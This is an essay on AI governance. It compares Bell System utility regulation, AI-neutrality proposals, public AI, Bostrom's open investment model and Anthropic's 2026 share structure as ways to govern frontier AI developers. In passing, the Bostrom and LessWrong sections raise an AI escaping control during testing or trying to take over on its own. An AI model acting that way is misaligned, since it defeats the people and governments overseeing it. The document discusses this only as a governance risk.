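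Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022) report in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* that Western Electric's share of the local companies' equipment purchases fell from 92 percent in 1982 to 58 percent in 1986. They compared patents in fields where Bell had been active with patents in similar fields where it had not. After the break-up, American inventors filed 19 percent more patents a year in Bell's fields, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 7 to 31 percent. Bell's own patenting fell by about 24 percent, though the number of its most important patents stayed roughly steady.

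Decades of regulating Bell's conduct had not achieved this, which is a good argument for separating a bottleneck from the businesses that depend on it. But the settlement imposed separation and equal access together, so the study cannot show how much either would have achieved alone.

### Narechania and Sitaraman's case

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) describes an industry with four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. Almost all new applications depend on a few companies in the lower layers, so the industry is less competitive than the constant arrival of applications makes it look. Those companies can overcharge, copy their customers' products or favour their own. Concentration also leaves the country exposed if one supplier fails, and it gives a few owners great wealth and political influence.

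The two law professors want rules in place before the harm occurs, because antitrust cases come afterwards. The Bell case supports their argument, since ten years passed between the government's complaint and the break-up. The tools they propose come mostly from the law of railways, telephones and power companies. They include separation, equal access, price regulation and interoperability, the modern form of interconnection.

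Narechania and Sitaraman reject the common objection that AI changes too quickly to regulate. They argue that the industry's structure changes slowly even though its models change quickly, and that delay gives the companies time to entrench themselves. Later market figures partly support their argument. OpenAI's share of the market for paid access to models fell from about half at the end of 2023 to 27 percent in 2025. Anthropic had taken the lead by then with 40 percent, and Google had 21 percent, but three companies still held 88 percent of the market.

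### Equal access to models

*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) proposes a law whose main clause follows the 1934 Act. It would apply to companies that sell access to foundation models, the general models on which other companies build applications. These providers could not discriminate unreasonably between similar customers in price, speed, reliability or model versions. A provider's own applications would count as customers. If Anthropic gave a new model to its coding tool, Claude Code, it would normally have to offer the model to competing coding tools at the same time.

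The law would also forbid a company to:

- make customers buy an unrelated product to get access to a model
- give its affiliates first claim on scarce computing power
- charge customers for switching models or using several at once
- use a customer's confidential business information to compete with it

Companies would have to post all their prices and discounts, and their policies on refusing service. They could still charge more for faster service, as long as the terms were reasonable.

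The main example in *AI Neutrality* is Windsurf, a start-up whose coding tool relied heavily on Anthropic's Claude models. In the spring of 2025, the press reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. Anthropic then told Windsurf that it would cut off access to some Claude models within five days. Anthropic said it was saving capacity for lasting partnerships, and one of its founders said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Some of Windsurf's users left for competitors. OpenAI never completed the purchase, and by January 2026 Windsurf offered Claude again, along with models from several other developers.

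Ramzanali and Rajan say their rule would have prevented the cut-off. That is consistent with the telephone precedent, in which Bell had to connect long-distance companies that were taking its business. But Anthropic had a reason for caution that Bell did not, because a competitor can use a model's answers to train its own, whereas it could not learn to build a telephone network by making calls on one. A workable rule might let companies forbid training on their models' answers while still requiring them to serve a competitor's ordinary customers.

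Tom Wheeler chaired the FCC in 2015, when it adopted net neutrality, a rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. He and Ramzanali call for a similar rule for AI models in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (2026). They note that the European Union already bans this kind of favouritism by large digital platforms, but that the European Commission recently decided not to extend the law to generative AI.

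Net neutrality also shows how easily such rules can be undone. The FCC repealed its rules in 2017 and restored them in 2024. In January 2025 a federal appeals court struck them down, holding that the FCC lacked the authority it had claimed under existing law. An AI rule would be safer in a new act of Congress, the route Ramzanali and Rajan prefer.

### Setting prices for a changing product

A regulator can require equal access without deciding what a fair price is. Price control does require that decision, and it suited the telephone because a call in 1950 was much the same product as a call in 1940. AI developers replace their models within months, so if a regulator took a year to review a company's costs, it might approve a price for a model after customers had stopped buying it.

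The Bell formula could also raise prices. Ramzanali and Rajan report that OpenAI and Anthropic were losing billions of dollars a year, so a rule that let them recover their costs plus a return would let them charge more. The flaw that Averch and Johnson found would matter too, because a company that earned a guaranteed return on its data centres would have a reason to build even more of them. That incentive would work against using regulation to slow the race.

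Rules requiring published prices and equal treatment work much better in a changing market, because the regulator only has to compare what similar customers pay. If price control has a place, it is probably in cloud computing, where Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the market and an hour on a given chip is easier to define than an answer from a model.

Price control did help research in one way, by letting Bell include the cost of Bell Labs in its prices. Watzinger and colleagues think this is probably why losing its patents reduced Bell's research so little. AI companies instead depend on investors who can lose patience. However, Bell could be patient partly because it had so little competition.

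### Where to separate the companies

The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research centre at Vanderbilt University that Sitaraman directs, proposes separating software from hardware in *After the AI Crash* (2026). Under the proposal, a company that develops AI models or applications could not own data centres, chip businesses or power plants, but it could still rent computing power. Google's parent company would sell its cloud and chip divisions, Microsoft would spin off its cloud business, and Nvidia would sell its stakes in AI developers.

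The purpose is mainly financial, because chip and cloud companies now invest in the developers that buy from them, which can make demand look stronger than it is. The paper compares its plan to the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, which separated ordinary banks from investment banks after the Wall Street crash. Separation could also make access fairer. A Federal Trade Commission investigation found that one cloud company had given a large AI developer it partnered with priority over a start-up for access to leading chips.

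But the paper advises against separating models from applications for now, because products such as ChatGPT and Claude Code develop together with the models behind them. Companies could therefore keep the combination that most resembles Bell. Windsurf complained about a model supplier that sold a competing application, and a separate owner for the data centres would not have helped. If the paper is right that splitting models from applications would do too much damage, equal access would have to work without separation, and in Bell's case it largely didn't.

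The proposed split would also weaken security, because the law would require developers to keep their model weights in other companies' buildings. Many already do, but they can now choose to keep them in their own.

### Public AI alongside regulated companies

The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator also wants the government to run its own AI services. In a 2024 paper on national security, Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal defined "public AI" as publicly owned and operated parts of the industry, such as data centres and models, combined with utility-style regulation of private companies. Nobody would have to use the public service. It would give agencies an alternative if a supplier overcharged them or withdrew its service, and give officials enough expertise to judge what companies were selling.

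This stops well short of nationalisation, because private owners would keep their companies. It also differs from Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to transfer 50 percent of the equity in the largest AI companies to the public. Abdul for Senate's *First, Do No Harm* (2026), the platform of a Senate candidate in Michigan, endorses that bill. Public shareholding would give the public profits and perhaps control, but it would not give anyone a second supplier.

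Glenn Lockwood, who works in AI infrastructure, attacks the 2024 paper in *A critique of the call for public AI*. He objects mainly to its suggestion of "more affordable mission-driven staff", which he calls absurd when private labs pay so much for the same people. He adds that most of the money would go on duplicating data centres and models, while the public benefits the paper describes come from applications.

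Lockwood also points out that the government has for decades provided large computers for science through contractors, without owning a chipmaker. The Genesis Mission has since followed much the same approach. Lockwood's point is a strong objection to a complete public industry, but a weaker one to a public cloud, which contractors could build and run under public ownership. *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a list of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's papers, includes a proposal for Congress to turn stranded data centres into a public cloud after a crash. That would reduce the cost of duplication but would not solve the shortage of people who can train frontier models.

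His objection to the regulatory half is that a power company cannot leave its customers, while AI companies could move to a country without such rules. The law that Ramzanali and Rajan drafted partly addresses this because it covers anyone who offers a model across American borders, so a company that moved would still have to follow the rules to sell to Americans. But it could avoid them elsewhere, and a foreign competitor that never sold to Americans would not have to follow them at all.

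### Dangerous users

A telephone company carries its customers' words, usually without needing to know what they are, but an AI company's model produces words or computer code, which a customer may want to use to attack a hospital's network. Safety may therefore require the company to monitor how people use its models and refuse some customers, which seems to conflict with a duty to serve everyone.

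Advocates can reply that the duty to serve was never absolute. Telephone companies had to meet only reasonable requests. Innkeepers, who have had a similar duty in English law since at least the fourteenth century, could refuse a violent guest. Ramzanali and Rajan would let AI companies refuse foreign adversaries, people under sanctions and customers who pose security risks.

Their draft does not quite achieve this. One clause lists things the law does not require a company to do, such as serving a foreign adversary, but the list also includes protecting against fraud and illegal activity. Read literally, the clause excuses companies from guarding against misuse, when it should let them refuse service to prevent it. A court would probably reach the intended result anyway, since the draft bans only "unjust or unreasonable" discrimination, but Congress should correct the wording.

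A harder problem is that a company could refuse to serve a competitor by calling it a security risk, and the evidence might be too sensitive to publish. A company might also keep serving a suspicious customer because it feared a lawsuit. Reviewers with expertise in both competition and security would have to examine refusals quickly and in confidence. Ramzanali and Rajan leave open which agency would enforce the law.

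This problem would arise most often with the most capable models. A developer might reasonably give a new model to a few security teams first, so they could fix weaknesses before attackers found them. Congress could allow this by applying the full duty to serve only after general release, but companies might then delay general release to give their own applications a head start. A time limit on this early period, which a regulator could extend for safety reasons, would reduce that temptation.

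### Several companies where there was one

Bell had no serious competitor for local calls in most places. Lockwood disputes that there is "little competition" in AI, because companies are fighting so hard over staff, chips and customers. Customers can also download open-weight models and run them themselves, so they depend less on any one developer than Bell's customers did on Bell. Windsurf survived partly because it could offer other models.

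Ramzanali and Rajan reply that the market may produce a "serial monopoly", in which each new leader has great power for a few months. They say that could be long enough to ruin a start-up, and that a temporary lead might become permanent if AI begins to improve itself. The point about start-ups is convincing, because a small company can fail in the time it takes to rebuild its product around another model. The possibility of a permanent lead is a reason to prepare rules, but it does not show that today's companies have Bell's power.

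A duty of equal treatment can apply even where companies compete, as it did to medieval inns, which the law required to take in travellers. Price control is harder to justify under competition, which can itself limit prices, perhaps better than a regulator would. The case for treating AI as a public utility is therefore much stronger for access than for prices. Even the access rule may be too broad as drafted, since it has no minimum size and would apply to a new developer with ten customers as strictly as to Google.

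## Companies build it and the world may invest: Bostrom's open investment model

American telephone law protected AT&T's customers but let the stock market determine who owned the company. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's open global investment model also addresses ownership, combining government rules with worldwide share ownership and a promise by the host government not to seize the business. He calls the model "basically the status quo" and says he offers it for comparison and without strong conviction.

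### How AGI Corp would work

Bostrom's fullest example is an American company called AGI Corp. It could be an ordinary corporation or a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Its shares would trade on a stock exchange, and the first sale would spread them widely. Individuals, pension funds, charities and foreign governments could buy them, even rival powers, perhaps with a limit of 20 percent for any one country.

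The company could sell several classes of share. In Bostrom's illustration, all shares earn profits, but a Class A share has one vote, a Class B share 10 and a Class C share 1,000. Anyone in the world could buy Class A shares. Only citizens of countries that had agreed to a framework for responsible AI could buy Class B and Class C shares. Founders might receive some of the Class C shares. The United States could offer Class C shares to countries that joined its restrictions on chip exports.

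A small holding of Class C shares would carry many votes. If AGI Corp had a billion Class A shares and a million Class C shares, the Class C holders would have as many votes as the Class A holders while owning only a thousandth of the company.

The model comes in two versions, and Bostrom does not choose between them. In one, a single company leads. Governments subsidize it, deny its competitors advanced chips, and let it buy those competitors without antitrust trouble. In the other, several companies compete, much as they do now. The choice depends on what AGI is like. If it resembles earlier technologies, competition should bring faster progress and lower prices. If the main danger is a superintelligence that escapes human control, the leading developer needs a large enough lead to stop and test its safeguards.

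In both versions the host government sets the safety rules. It could forbid a product, stop the company from developing stronger models until it met certain standards, and vet technical staff. But Bostrom expects AI to advance too fast for ordinary rule-making, and compares relying on it to running a military campaign by issuing regulations. He suggests regular meetings between the company and a government task force, officials stationed inside the company, or a standing oversight board.

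The government would also promise, ideally in laws and treaties, not to nationalise AGI Corp, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares. The company could make seizure harder by keeping some data centres and model weights abroad, and several countries might hold keys to shut down the American data centres remotely.

### Why shares rather than a treaty

Bostrom gives three reasons for the model. It relies on property law, which may hold up better under strain than an institution invented for AGI. It spreads profits and votes among powerful people who might otherwise attack the project. It also has a realistic chance of being adopted, because it requires little from the companies, investors and governments that would have to agree.

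Bostrom supports the first reason with the American record on international promises. In 1943 and 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing that their atomic cooperation would continue after the war, but Congress ended it in 1946. If Congress passes a law that conflicts with an already ratified treaty, American courts apply the law. A foreign shareholder, however, can sue in those courts for the compensation that the Fifth Amendment requires.

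Another of Bostrom's examples suggests that compensation may not be enough. In the 1870s the United States seized the Black Hills of South Dakota, which an 1868 treaty had guaranteed to the Sioux. The Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that the seizure was illegal and awarded the Sioux about $100 million, but they have refused the money because they want the land. A government that bought AGI shares to influence the technology would be in much the same position if it got its money back but lost its votes. Bostrom also concedes that emergency laws have let the United States freeze or seize foreign property, and the rivals he most wants to reassure would be the investors most exposed to those laws.

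The second reason has a drawback that Bostrom does not dwell on. He thinks AGI companies will need influential friends even more than defence firms do, because defence firms employ voters in many districts, while an AGI company might make enormous profits and be blamed for unemployment. Politicians and wealthy people who owned its shares would have a personal reason to oppose nationalisation, but they would have the same reason to oppose a costly safety rule. On LessWrong, an online forum where people debate AI risk, one commenter on the paper said that safety advocates who invest in AI labs would likewise lose a great deal of money if they lobbied for regulation.

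### A veto for the company and a veto for the government

A Manhattan Project for AGI would need only the government's approval. Under open investment, Bostrom argues, a dangerous project would need the consent of both the company and the government, because the company could decline to build a model it thought too risky and the government could forbid one that failed its standards.

The government already has something like this power. A federal directive to Anthropic made two models unavailable for 18 days in June 2026. The directive barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to CNA's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). Anthropic called the move disproportionate but switched off both models for everyone, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US order to block foreign access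 to Anthropic's top models*. Foreign investors have reason to worry, because they could own part of a company and still lose access to its best products overnight. Bostrom expects host governments to impose restrictions of this kind.

The company's veto is weaker. Bostrom lists the Defense Production Act among the tools that give Washington much of its control over defence firms, and the President could use it on an AI company that refused an order. The vetoes could also become less independent. Officials who work inside the company every day can react quickly, but they may come to share its aims, or the company may come to depend on their approval. And if both sides are determined to beat China, neither will use its veto, even though a veto would matter most then.

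### Bostrom's comparison with the other models

Bostrom compares open investment with each of the main alternatives. He presents the comparison as brief and tentative, and most of it favours his own model.

| Alternative | What Bostrom thinks open investment does better | What he grants the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Needs no massive public funding; suits current companies, staff and investors; gives foreigners profits and influence; divides power between company and government; keeps the work in civil society, outside the security state | Nothing specific |
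| CERN | Needs no massive public funding; quicker to set up; uses a tested legal form; easier to protect from spies; probably develops AI faster | Perhaps fairer between countries than a national project; states might give up their own projects for a joint body more readily than for an American company |
| Intelsat | Admits private investors, who would resist a seizure; needs no treaty and little state money; leaves companies to run their own projects | Greater legitimacy; better tax treatment for other countries; states might again give up their own projects more readily |

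Some countries may consider an official partnership between governments a more legitimate way to introduce AGI than a corporation, particularly a foreign one. Bostrom describes this advantage as intangible, but it could have practical effects. A government that has signed an agreement can tell its voters that it helped make the rules, but a pension fund that owns a few shares can't claim that.

A company pays most of its tax where it is based. Suppose an ally owns 2 percent of AGI Corp, which makes a profit of $100 billion and pays the American federal rate of 21 percent. The US Treasury collects $21 billion first, and the ally's share of the remaining $79 billion is $1.58 billion instead of $2 billion. The United States could exempt foreign investors, but Bostrom thinks other countries would be more likely to win that concession in an Intelsat-style agreement.

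Private ownership is what most distinguishes the model from Intelsat. Bostrom compares it to the way multinational companies protect a mine or pipeline in a country with weak courts by partnering with prominent local families. Here, the government that might seize the project is that of the United States. He adds that a wholly private company could provoke resentment among people who felt left out, so states and public funds should hold some shares.

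### What the inequality figures measure

The richest 1 percent of people own almost half of the world's wealth, so a model that distributes AGI through share purchases looks very unequal. Bostrom answers that a national project would be worse, because Americans are only 4.2 percent of humanity and everyone else would own nothing.

He measures this with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to almost 1, when one person has everything. To calculate it, economists line people up from poorest to richest and plot how much of the total the poorest 10 percent hold, then the poorest 20 percent, and so on. If B is the area under this curve, the coefficient is:

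G = 1 − 2B

Suppose all Americans own an AGI project equally and nobody else owns any of it. The curve stays at zero for the first 95.8 percent of humanity and then climbs in a straight line to 1. The area under it is a triangle with a base of 0.042 and a height of 1:

B = ½ × 0.042 × 1 = 0.021

G = 1 − (2 × 0.021) = 0.958

Bostrom rounds this to 0.96. For comparison, the coefficient for the world's wealth was 0.889 in 2022. No standard database gives a coefficient for world share ownership, but shares are more concentrated than other wealth. In the United States, for example, the top 1 percent own 54 percent of listed shares and about 35 percent of all wealth. Bostrom therefore estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for world share ownership.

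The gap between 0.96 and 0.91 is larger than it looks. When a fraction of humanity owns everything in equal shares, the coefficient is 1 minus that fraction. A coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 is therefore equivalent to 8 to 10 percent of people owning the project in equal shares, which is about twice the population of the United States.

The calculation makes a favorable assumption about each side. It assumes that Americans would share a national project equally, and that ownership of AGI Corp would follow the general pattern of share ownership, although founders and early investors usually keep large stakes in a young company. The calculation is an argument only against a national project. The nine founding countries in MacAskill's plan have a little over 9 percent of the world's people, so if their citizens owned a joint project equally, it would score about 0.91, the same as the stock market.

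Bostrom expects taxes on the profits to widen his model's advantage, because governments would spend the money on services for many people. But he acknowledges that much of that tax would go to the United States. He also considers a future so rich that a single generous owner could provide for everyone. Exactly how the profits were divided would then hardly matter, but people would still care who made the decisions.

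Bostrom applies his figures to influence as well as money, which is much harder to defend. Money is divided in proportion to profit shares, but someone with 1 percent of the votes may have no influence at all. Suppose seven people held 50.1 percent of a company's votes and the rest of humanity shared the other 49.9 percent equally. Votes would be distributed far more equally than wealth is, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.50, but the seven, voting together, would win every vote.

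Bostrom does address one kind of concentration, that of shareholder votes among fund managers. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together cast about a quarter of the votes in the largest American companies, which he compares to citizens handing decisions to elected representatives. The comparison is only partly convincing, because citizens have one vote each, while a person with no savings has no money to place with a fund manager.

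### Anthropic's listing as a test

On November 19, 2026, Anthropic became the first company whose main business is frontier AI to go public. The sale tests how open such an investment would be in practice. Anthropic (2026) announced that the public had bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought non-voting shares for another $26.0 billion. At that price the whole company was worth about $1.5 trillion, so the public bought roughly 6 percent of it.

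Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed with the US securities regulator on October 26, describes five classes of share:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, at most 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
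| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F (one share) | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |

Public shareholders therefore got a claim on profits and almost no power. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes the filing's warning that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" that shareholders vote on. The one exception is that if most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, their votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, but this would not affect their 50.1 percent voting share, since Class F carries votes without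 ownership. That share disappears only when fewer than three founders have remained at the company for 90 days.

The trust chooses most of the directors, so the founders do not have sole control. The filing describes the trustees, who include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, as independent and "financially disinterested". But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust would run the company only once enough founders had left. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

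Anthropic partly matches AGI Corp. It is a public benefit corporation, and its trust resembles the independent bodies that Bostrom hopes will hold shares on humanity's behalf. The founders' single share is an extreme version of his Class C. But Bostrom also wants countries to be able to earn stronger votes by accepting rules for responsible AI, and Anthropic has no share class for that.

Even if the world's investors owned Class A shares in the same pattern as other shares, the founders' 50.1 percent of the votes would halve the area under the curve and raise the inequality coefficient for votes to between 0.95 and 0.96, about the same as for a project owned only by Americans. This figure leaves out the trust, which no such coefficient can capture.

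The sale was also less open to the world than the model requires. Anthropic set aside up to 20 percent of the shares for individual investors, according to Revell's *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (2026). More than half of the roughly 1,200 institutions that placed orders received nothing. Americans did best and most Europeans got no shares, according to 中财网's *Anthropic"超级IPO"* (2026), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Those who missed out could buy on the exchange, but trading opened at $111.50, a third above the offer price, before the price fell back, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

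Institutions from mainland China and Hong Kong could not place orders in Anthropic's IPO. Several banks turned them away, citing American rules on the arms trade, according to Коммерсантъ's *Anthropic закрыла IPO для инвесторов из Китая* (2026), which also relies on Bloomberg's unnamed sources. Chinese investors met the same obstacle when SpaceX went public in June, according to The Business Times' *China investors being shut out* (2026). Excluding them is the clearest departure from Bostrom's model, because giving rivals a stake is one of its main purposes.

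Bostrom anticipated part of this difficulty when he listed reasons for AI companies to stay private, including hostile investors and the problem of explaining to Wall Street why the company gave up billions of dollars for an ethical reason. Founder control solves that problem by making other shareholders' votes nearly worthless. But a company whose outside shareholders had enough votes to reassure foreign governments would find it harder to sacrifice profit for safety.

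### Objections on LessWrong

Several LessWrong commenters thought the model changed too little. One asked what would happen under it if a company used AGI to take over the world, or if an AGI tried to do so on its own. Bostrom replied that the government could watch companies closely, and that people in a state laboratory might also use AGI to seize power. He called an AI acting on its own a danger under every model, but said his model at least gives two parties the chance to stop it. They have that chance only while the AI is still under control, because a veto over release would not stop a system that escaped during testing.

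The reply about companies depends on whether the government can see what they do, and outsiders already distrust them. On the day Anthropic set its share price, dozens of researchers and company founders signed an open letter against what they called its "reckless attempt to amass power". Ma (2026) quotes the letter in *Anthropic's record $81.3 billion IPO triggers public doubts over safety*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

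Another commenter worried about less dramatic abuses. The people who direct a company can use it for their own ends at other shareholders' expense, for example by biasing a chatbot towards a political party, and the pursuit of profit can corrupt an industry, as it did with tobacco. Bostrom answered that government officials and heads of charities also misuse their positions, so critics would have to show that companies are worse. He doubted that academic research could settle this, and thought the answer might depend on how far one trusts the particular people likely to be in charge.

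One commenter also objected that it would be unfair to reward early backers for taking a risk with everyone's lives. The commenter said they had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, for fear of adding to the risk from AI. The company's value has since grown about 1,500 times. Bostrom saw a presumption against taking wealth from people who had followed the existing rules, but suggested that governments could add new tax brackets, such as an extra 10 percent on gains above $1 trillion. Anthropic's founders would fall well below that threshold, since each owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth some $20 billion at the offer price.

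Bostrom calls the open investment model geographically neutral, but one commenter noted that China, the most likely alternative host, offers investors much weaker legal protection. Bostrom replied that a Chinese company would fit the model only if foreign shareholders could reasonably rely on their rights. This keeps the definition consistent, but it means that few countries could host such a company. Bostrom told another commenter, who wanted to halt AGI altogether, that open investment would be the wrong model in that case, because it only addresses how AGI should be developed if it is built.

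The model would not end the race to build AGI either. Bostrom accepts that rival governments would fear being cut off from American systems and would keep their own projects, even if they owned shares. He claims only that owning shares would make them somewhat less hurried than a national project would, and might persuade them to step back if everyone came to see racing as extremely dangerous. Anthropic's offering did little to test this claim because Chinese institutions could not buy into it.

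Companies in the same country would also keep racing each other. Bostrom observes that if one refuses to build a harmful product, another may build it for the profit. A single AGI Corp would remove that pressure within the country, but it would also give one company, and whoever controlled most of its votes, the kind of power that the commenters feared.

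## Does mainly commercial use decide which model fits?

Open investment, the telephone model and Intelsat all treat advanced AI as something to sell. Their advocates can argue that this makes them better guides than a bomb project or a physics laboratory:

1. An institution should suit the main use of the technology it runs.
2. People will use AGI mainly for commerce.
3. The best guides to AGI are therefore the institutions that ran commercial infrastructure, such as telephone and satellite networks.

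MacAskill and Hadshar open Forethought's report on Intelsat with a brief version of this argument. They expect people to use AGI "primarily for commercial purposes" but don't state the argument's first step. Tooze's point about AI's origins in search and advertising is different, because a technology can begin in one sector and end up mostly serving another.

Even a sound version of the argument would only narrow the choice. Intelsat, AT&T and Bostrom's AGI Corp are all commercial but have different owners, so choosing between them requires a criterion other than commercial use.

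### Three meanings of "mainly commercial"

"Mainly commercial use" could mean that customers and investors pay for the technology, that people use it mostly for ordinary business, or that its main dangers arise in ordinary business. A technology can be commercial in one of these senses and not in another.

For example, most users of GPS, the satellite navigation system, are civilians, but the American military pays for the satellites and operates them. Until 2000 the government deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, because its main worry was that enemies would use it to aim weapons. GPS also raises a problem for the first step of the argument, since a military institution has served civilian users well for decades.

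### Who pays for AI in 2026

Private customers pay for most of the AI that companies sell. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Franzen, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, 2026). In the third quarter, Anthropic took in about $17 billion and OpenAI $10 billion (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026). The two companies calculate revenue differently, so the combined $27 billion is only a rough figure.

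Much of this money comes from other businesses. PitchBook (2026) estimated in June that businesses supplied 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue, and counted more than 1,000 customers with contracts worth over $1 million a year. Blake (2026) reports in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* that business customers' share of revenue passed half in the third quarter at OpenAI, which sells more to individuals than Anthropic does.

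The military's share is tiny by comparison. In March the Defense Department declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain, and Anthropic sued. In a court filing summarised by The Standard, the company's head of public-sector sales predicted that it would lose more than $150 million a year from existing and expected Defense Department contracts. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Nears $20 Billion Revenue Run Rate Amid Pentagon Feud* (2026) reported that the company's revenue was then running at over $19 billion a year. The contracts therefore came to about 0.8 percent of revenue, and less without those Anthropic had not yet won.

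This is one company's figure and leaves out other parts of the government. According to Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (2026), federal spending on AI is also growing significantly. But government contracts would have to grow enormously to match private sales that rose fourteenfold in a year.

A small customer can still do a lot of damage. According to the same filings, Anthropic could lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other firms that depend on the Defense Department. Anthropic's chief executive replied in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the designation left the vast majority of customers unaffected, because it covered only work done directly under the department's contracts. The damage the Pentagon could do to the company therefore depended more on the reach of its legal powers than on its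 spending.

Investors pay too, and they are paying for future models as much as present ones. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and promised to spend roughly $800 billion on compute, which is nearly twelve years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI lost $13.5 billion on its operations in its latest quarter. Its customers therefore covered less than half of its costs. Both companies are using private money, but sales alone would not have paid for the build-up.

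### What people would use AGI for

Current sales are weak evidence about AGI, partly because businesses have only begun to use AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Garicano and Saa-Requejo's *Three theses on AI value capture* cites the Stanford AI Index for 2026, which found that in nearly every business function, agents did less than a tenth of the activity.

A better reason to expect mainly commercial use is that AGI could by definition do essentially all economically useful mental work, and most of that work is civilian. Armies employ analysts and engineers, but far fewer than banks, hospitals and software firms do. If the owners of AGI sell it freely, commercial use should greatly exceed military use.

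AI companies may not sell their strongest models freely. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's share prospectus as saying that the core of the company's business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. A company with that plan might keep its strongest model for its own researchers and sell a weaker one. Most people would then use AI as a commercial product, but the most important use of the best model would be to build its successor, a kind of use that neither the telephone nor the communications satellite had.

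### Did use choose the institution before?

Intelsat is a poor example of the first step. According to Forethought's report, the United States shared its satellites because they were strategically important. In the autumn of 1960, a report for Lyndon Johnson, then a senator, made the first call for a government-led global system, citing national security, mostly in the sense of influence abroad. A system that followed commercial demand would have looked more like the one AT&T was planning.

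The US government also helped create commercial demand for satellites because of a strategic decision it had already made. Telephone companies planned to add much more cable capacity across the Atlantic by 1966, which might have taken the calls that Intelsat needed. American officials therefore pressed AT&T to tell its European partners that it preferred satellites wherever either satellites or cables would do.

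Although the United States wanted partners in Intelsat for strategic reasons, commercial use explains how the partnership worked, since the members could divide costs and income only because customers were paying. This supports part of the case for the Intelsat model, but commercial use seems to be a better guide to an institution's rules than to who should own it.

Nuclear power is a harder case for the argument, because the institution came before the commercial use. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the federal government owned the country's nuclear fuel and the plants that made it, and companies could not run their own nuclear power stations. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let the Atomic Energy Commission license private companies to build and own reactors. In 1957 Congress also limited companies' liability for accidents, because insurers would not cover the full risk. The first large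 nuclear plant built entirely with private money, Dresden in Illinois, began commercial service in 1960.

It is risky to infer the right institution from a technology's main use when the existing institution has helped to determine that use. In 1950, nuclear technology was mainly military, so someone judging by its main use would have concluded that a state monopoly suited it. But there was no nuclear power industry partly because the monopoly ruled one out, and partly because the engineering was immature. Similarly, AI companies sell mostly to businesses today in part because governments let them.

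The 1954 Act supports a more modest principle, that an institution should suit the use its founders want. Congress wanted private power stations and changed the law to get them, but it kept weapons in government hands. It could separate the two because they use different fuel. Most power stations use uranium enriched to a few percent, far too low for a bomb, which normally needs about 90 percent. The government kept the enrichment plants, which could make either kind, until the 1990s.

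It may help to ask which part of a technology has both commercial and military uses, and who should hold it. For nuclear power that part was the enrichment plant, and for AI it may be the model itself.

### One model for both uses

Armed forces could launch their own satellites and leave ordinary traffic to Intelsat. Military and civilian use were still not fully separate, because the Defense Department wanted to use the civilian network for everything except classified messages.

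AI companies sell much the same models to commercial and government customers. Amodei (2026) wrote in February, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, that national security agencies used Claude extensively for work such as intelligence analysis and simulation. OpenAI, Google and xAI also have contracts with the military, according to Biddle (2026) in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*.

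The Pentagon has moved some way towards separate systems. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that in September it was preparing to take all its classified work off Anthropic's models by October and had begun to introduce frontier models tuned, or trained further, for military use. Tuning can change a model's behaviour and military knowledge, but most of its ability still comes from the general training that made it useful to businesses.

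Bostrom adds that, even if the models were entirely separate, a country that used AGI only to grow its economy could pull so far ahead of others that it also gained a military advantage. Rival governments would therefore have reason to worry about the commercial product even if no military ever used it.

### The cryptography findings

Cryptography research has provided the clearest test of whether commercial and security uses can be kept apart. Cryptography protects bank transfers, private messages and state secrets with mathematical problems meant to be too hard to solve. A model that is good at mathematics and programming may find a way to solve them.

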